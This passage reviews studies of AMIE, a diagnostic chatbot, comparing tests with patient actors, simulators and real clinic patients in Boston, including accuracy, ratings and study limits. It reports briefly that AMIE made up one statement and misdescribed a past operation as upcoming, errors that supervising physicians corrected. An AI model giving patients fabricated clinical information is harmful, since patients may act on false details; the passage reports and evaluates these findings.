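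The largest gap was in perception and examination, partly because the doctors often relied on questions where AMIE asked patients to perform movements on camera. The published example rubric, for a woman with gastritis, gives this area 4 of the 20 points. Using the same weights for the other rubrics would reproduce both overall scores. If those rubrics do use them, this area accounts for about a third of the 15-point gap between AMIE and the doctors. Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much these examinations are worth relative to the effort they demand of patients. AMIE's diagnoses were about as accurate by text, without seeing the patient, as by video.

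Other features of the design favoured AMIE. It wrote several drafts of its diagnosis and treatment plan after each consultation and combined them. The doctors had to switch off their cameras because AMIE has no face, which probably made it harder for them to build rapport. The actors still tended to favour the doctors on rapport and partnership, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evaluators could often identify AMIE's consultations by its synthetic voice.

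### What the automatic tests predicted

The model grader's overall scores in the pilot were within about 3 points of the human marks in the main study, including those for AMIE by text (72.4% and 75%). The match was worse on treatment plans, where the doctors were 5 points ahead in the grader's scores but AMIE was 12 points ahead in the human evaluators' marks. The pilot was so small that chance could explain this reversal. The two sets of marks also come from different consultations, so similar averages don't show that the grader and the evaluators would give similar marks to the same consultation.

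The pilot still used patient actors. Nagda and colleagues also ran multi-turn tests on 20 older scenarios, with a patient simulator in place of the actors and a model as the grader. The full system scored 87%, compared with 71% for the talking part alone. The 87% is close to the 83% from human evaluators, but the scenarios and rubrics differed, so the match is weak evidence.

The simulator also made physical signs too easy to detect. If AMIE asked the simulated patient to press on the abdomen, the patient might answer "Sure" with a wince described in a caption, so AMIE did not have to see it. The developers used these tests to improve the design, but the study with actors had no version without the planning part, so it can't confirm the 16-point gain. Nagda and colleagues consider the automatic tests useful for comparing versions of a system but not a replacement for trials with people.

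A third set of tests used 500 short audio and video examples, more than half of them based on videos of real patients. AMIE scored 59% overall, 24% on tremors and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary movement of the eyes. The study with actors could not have shown all of these weaknesses, because it left out signs that actors can't imitate. The 91% diagnostic accuracy in that study therefore applies to illnesses that actors can portray convincingly.

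### Patients at a Boston clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE on patients at one academic primary care practice in Boston from April to November 2025. This version used text chat and the older Gemini 2.5 models. The developers had refined it with feedback from clinicians and conversations with simulated patients. The patients had urgent appointments, but clinic staff had already judged that they didn't need emergency care.

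Up to five days before the appointment, AMIE took the patient's history and presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and spoke to the patient immediately afterwards. The patient's own doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 of these also attended their appointment. Most of the others dropped out because of technical problems or departures from the protocol. Two had to stop because they wanted to discuss a topic outside the study's scope (pregnancy in one case, mental health in the other) instead of the complaint in their booking. A patient actor would change the topic like this only if the script called for it.

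The supervising physicians were to stop a chat if they saw a risk of harm, if AMIE seriously distressed the patient or if the patient asked to stop. They did not have to stop any of the 100 chats. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, since at that rate there would be a 5% chance of no stops in 100 chats (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If each of the clinic's 1,452 urgent visits during the study period had included a chat, a 3% rate would mean about 44 stops.

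The supervisors sometimes added to or corrected what AMIE had told the patient. The preprint describes three cases. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the supervisor explained when to seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming.

Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced in October that the study had appeared in *The Lancet*. The published version seems to count more interventions than the three in the preprint. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one made-up statement and five chats in which clinical information was added, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives the total as up to six. That is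 still a small number, but two of the preprint's three cases concerned emergencies, where an omission could matter most if no doctor were watching. Hits Radio also reports that a doctor rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious.

### Accuracy against later diagnoses

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The match was among AMIE's top three diagnoses for 75% of patients and first for 56%.

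The 56% is far below the 91% from the video study, but the two studies differ in several ways. The video study used newer models, and each of its scenarios had one diagnosis fixed in advance. In a clinic, a complaint often clears up before anyone confirms its cause. For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test.

AMIE may also have influenced the reference diagnoses in those 52 cases, because they came from the doctors, many of whom had read AMIE's list before they saw the patient. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in this group than among the 46 patients with a confirming test, but the difference wasn't significant.

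AMIE's confidence in its diagnosis rose during the conversation whether or not the diagnosis was right, and did not predict accuracy. Some systems, such as those in MediQ, use a confidence threshold to decide when to stop asking questions. With confidence like AMIE's, a threshold would not reliably separate the patients who need more questions from those who don't.

### Comparison with the clinic's doctors

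Eight physicians rated the diagnoses and plans from AMIE and the doctors without labels, with three raters for each patient. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective. AMIE did not repeat the clear advantage over doctors that it had shown with patient actors.

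The doctors could examine the patient and read the medical records, and many also had AMIE's transcript, so this was not a comparison between AMIE and unaided doctors. AMIE had only the chat, and its results are impressive for a system with so little information, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 98.

The raters may also have recognized AMIE's work more often than the study suggests. Brodeur and colleagues report that raters guessed the source correctly in only 59% of cases. But the raters made a guess in only 84% of cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right (59 / 84).

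The studies with actors were a better guide to physicians' ratings of the conversations than to patients' ratings. Physicians rated AMIE's conversations even more highly than in the first trial, though the model was also newer. Patients gave lower ratings than the actors had in earlier studies, most clearly on trust. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest. Actors have no private information at stake, which may explain why this did not show up in the earlier studies.

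In 43 of the 98 conversations, the physicians rated it acceptable that AMIE had left out family history. A fixed checklist like AIPatient Arena's would have deducted points for the omission.

### Limits of the clinic study

The study had no control group, so it can't show that patients who used AMIE had better appointments than they would have had otherwise. The title of Schaekermann's announcement, that AI could improve relationships between patients and physicians, is a stronger claim than this design can support. The claim fits what doctors and patients said in interviews, but the ten doctors interviewed were those who had seen the most study patients. Doctors returned questionnaires for 60 visits; they had read AMIE's output before 44 of these and found it helpful in 33.

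The study also limited participation to patients who had a laptop or desktop computer and whose main language was English, and it excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom are over 60. Nobody in the study needed emergency care, so AMIE's ability to recognize an emergency remains untested in real patients.

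Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for both the clinic study and the video study, and many of the researchers work for Google. In the Hits Radio report, Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, calls for larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care. The researchers say their evidence doesn't yet support using AMIE autonomously for diagnosis, triage or management.

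### What each kind of patient can reveal

| Who plays the patient | What the test can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patient simulator | Crude failures; differences between versions of a system over many cheap conversations | Guarded or distrustful patients; physical signs that the doctor model has to notice |
| Patient actor | How a system compares with doctors on identical cases | Illnesses nobody can act; concerns about privacy; later health |
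| Member of the public with a scenario | Whether laypeople mention the right facts and make good decisions afterwards | Details missing from the scenario; the effects of real pain and fear |
| Clinic patient | Unexpected complaints, trust, practical obstacles and the eventual diagnosis | Rare harms, if the sample is small; unsupervised use, if doctors are watching |

Clinic patients are the most realistic of the four, but a clinic study isn't necessarily the best test. Brodeur and colleagues could not have the same patient seen by both AMIE and a doctor who knew nothing of AMIE's findings, which is easy to arrange with an actor. They also did not test what patients would have done with AMIE's advice alone.

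### Why AMIE's results are compatible with Oxford's

In the Oxford study, members of the public who used general chatbots did worse at naming relevant conditions than people who used their normal sources. AMIE's good results in Boston don't contradict this, partly because Brodeur and colleagues scored AMIE's list of diagnoses, while the Oxford team scored the user's final answer. The closest Oxford equivalent to AMIE's score is how often the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition, which was 66% to 73%. AMIE's top three diagnoses included the final one for 75% of patients. These rates are fairly close, although the cases and the standards for a correct answer differ.

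The Boston patients also didn't have to decide where to seek care, because clinic staff had ruled out emergencies and every patient already had an appointment. If a patient misunderstood or forgot what AMIE had told them, the supervising physician could clear it up the same day, or their own doctor could at the visit. In the Oxford study, participants who misunderstood or forgot what the model had told them usually gave a wrong answer.

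AMIE also directs the conversation more than a general chatbot does. It moves through set phases, from the opening complaint to the history and then to questions that distinguish between the likely diagnoses. Before giving its assessment, it summarizes what the patient has said and invites corrections. It therefore has several chances to ask about a detail the patient forgot to mention, such as where the pain is, whereas most of the Oxford users had to work out for themselves what information the chatbot needed.

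Finally, the Boston patients had the problems they were describing, so their answers weren't limited to what a scenario contained. They also had a reason to answer carefully, because they knew a physician was watching and their own doctor would receive the transcript. Nagda and colleagues cite an experiment in which people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were writing to a chatbot instead of a physician. Patients who used AMIE alone at home might therefore give it less useful information, even if it asked the same questions.
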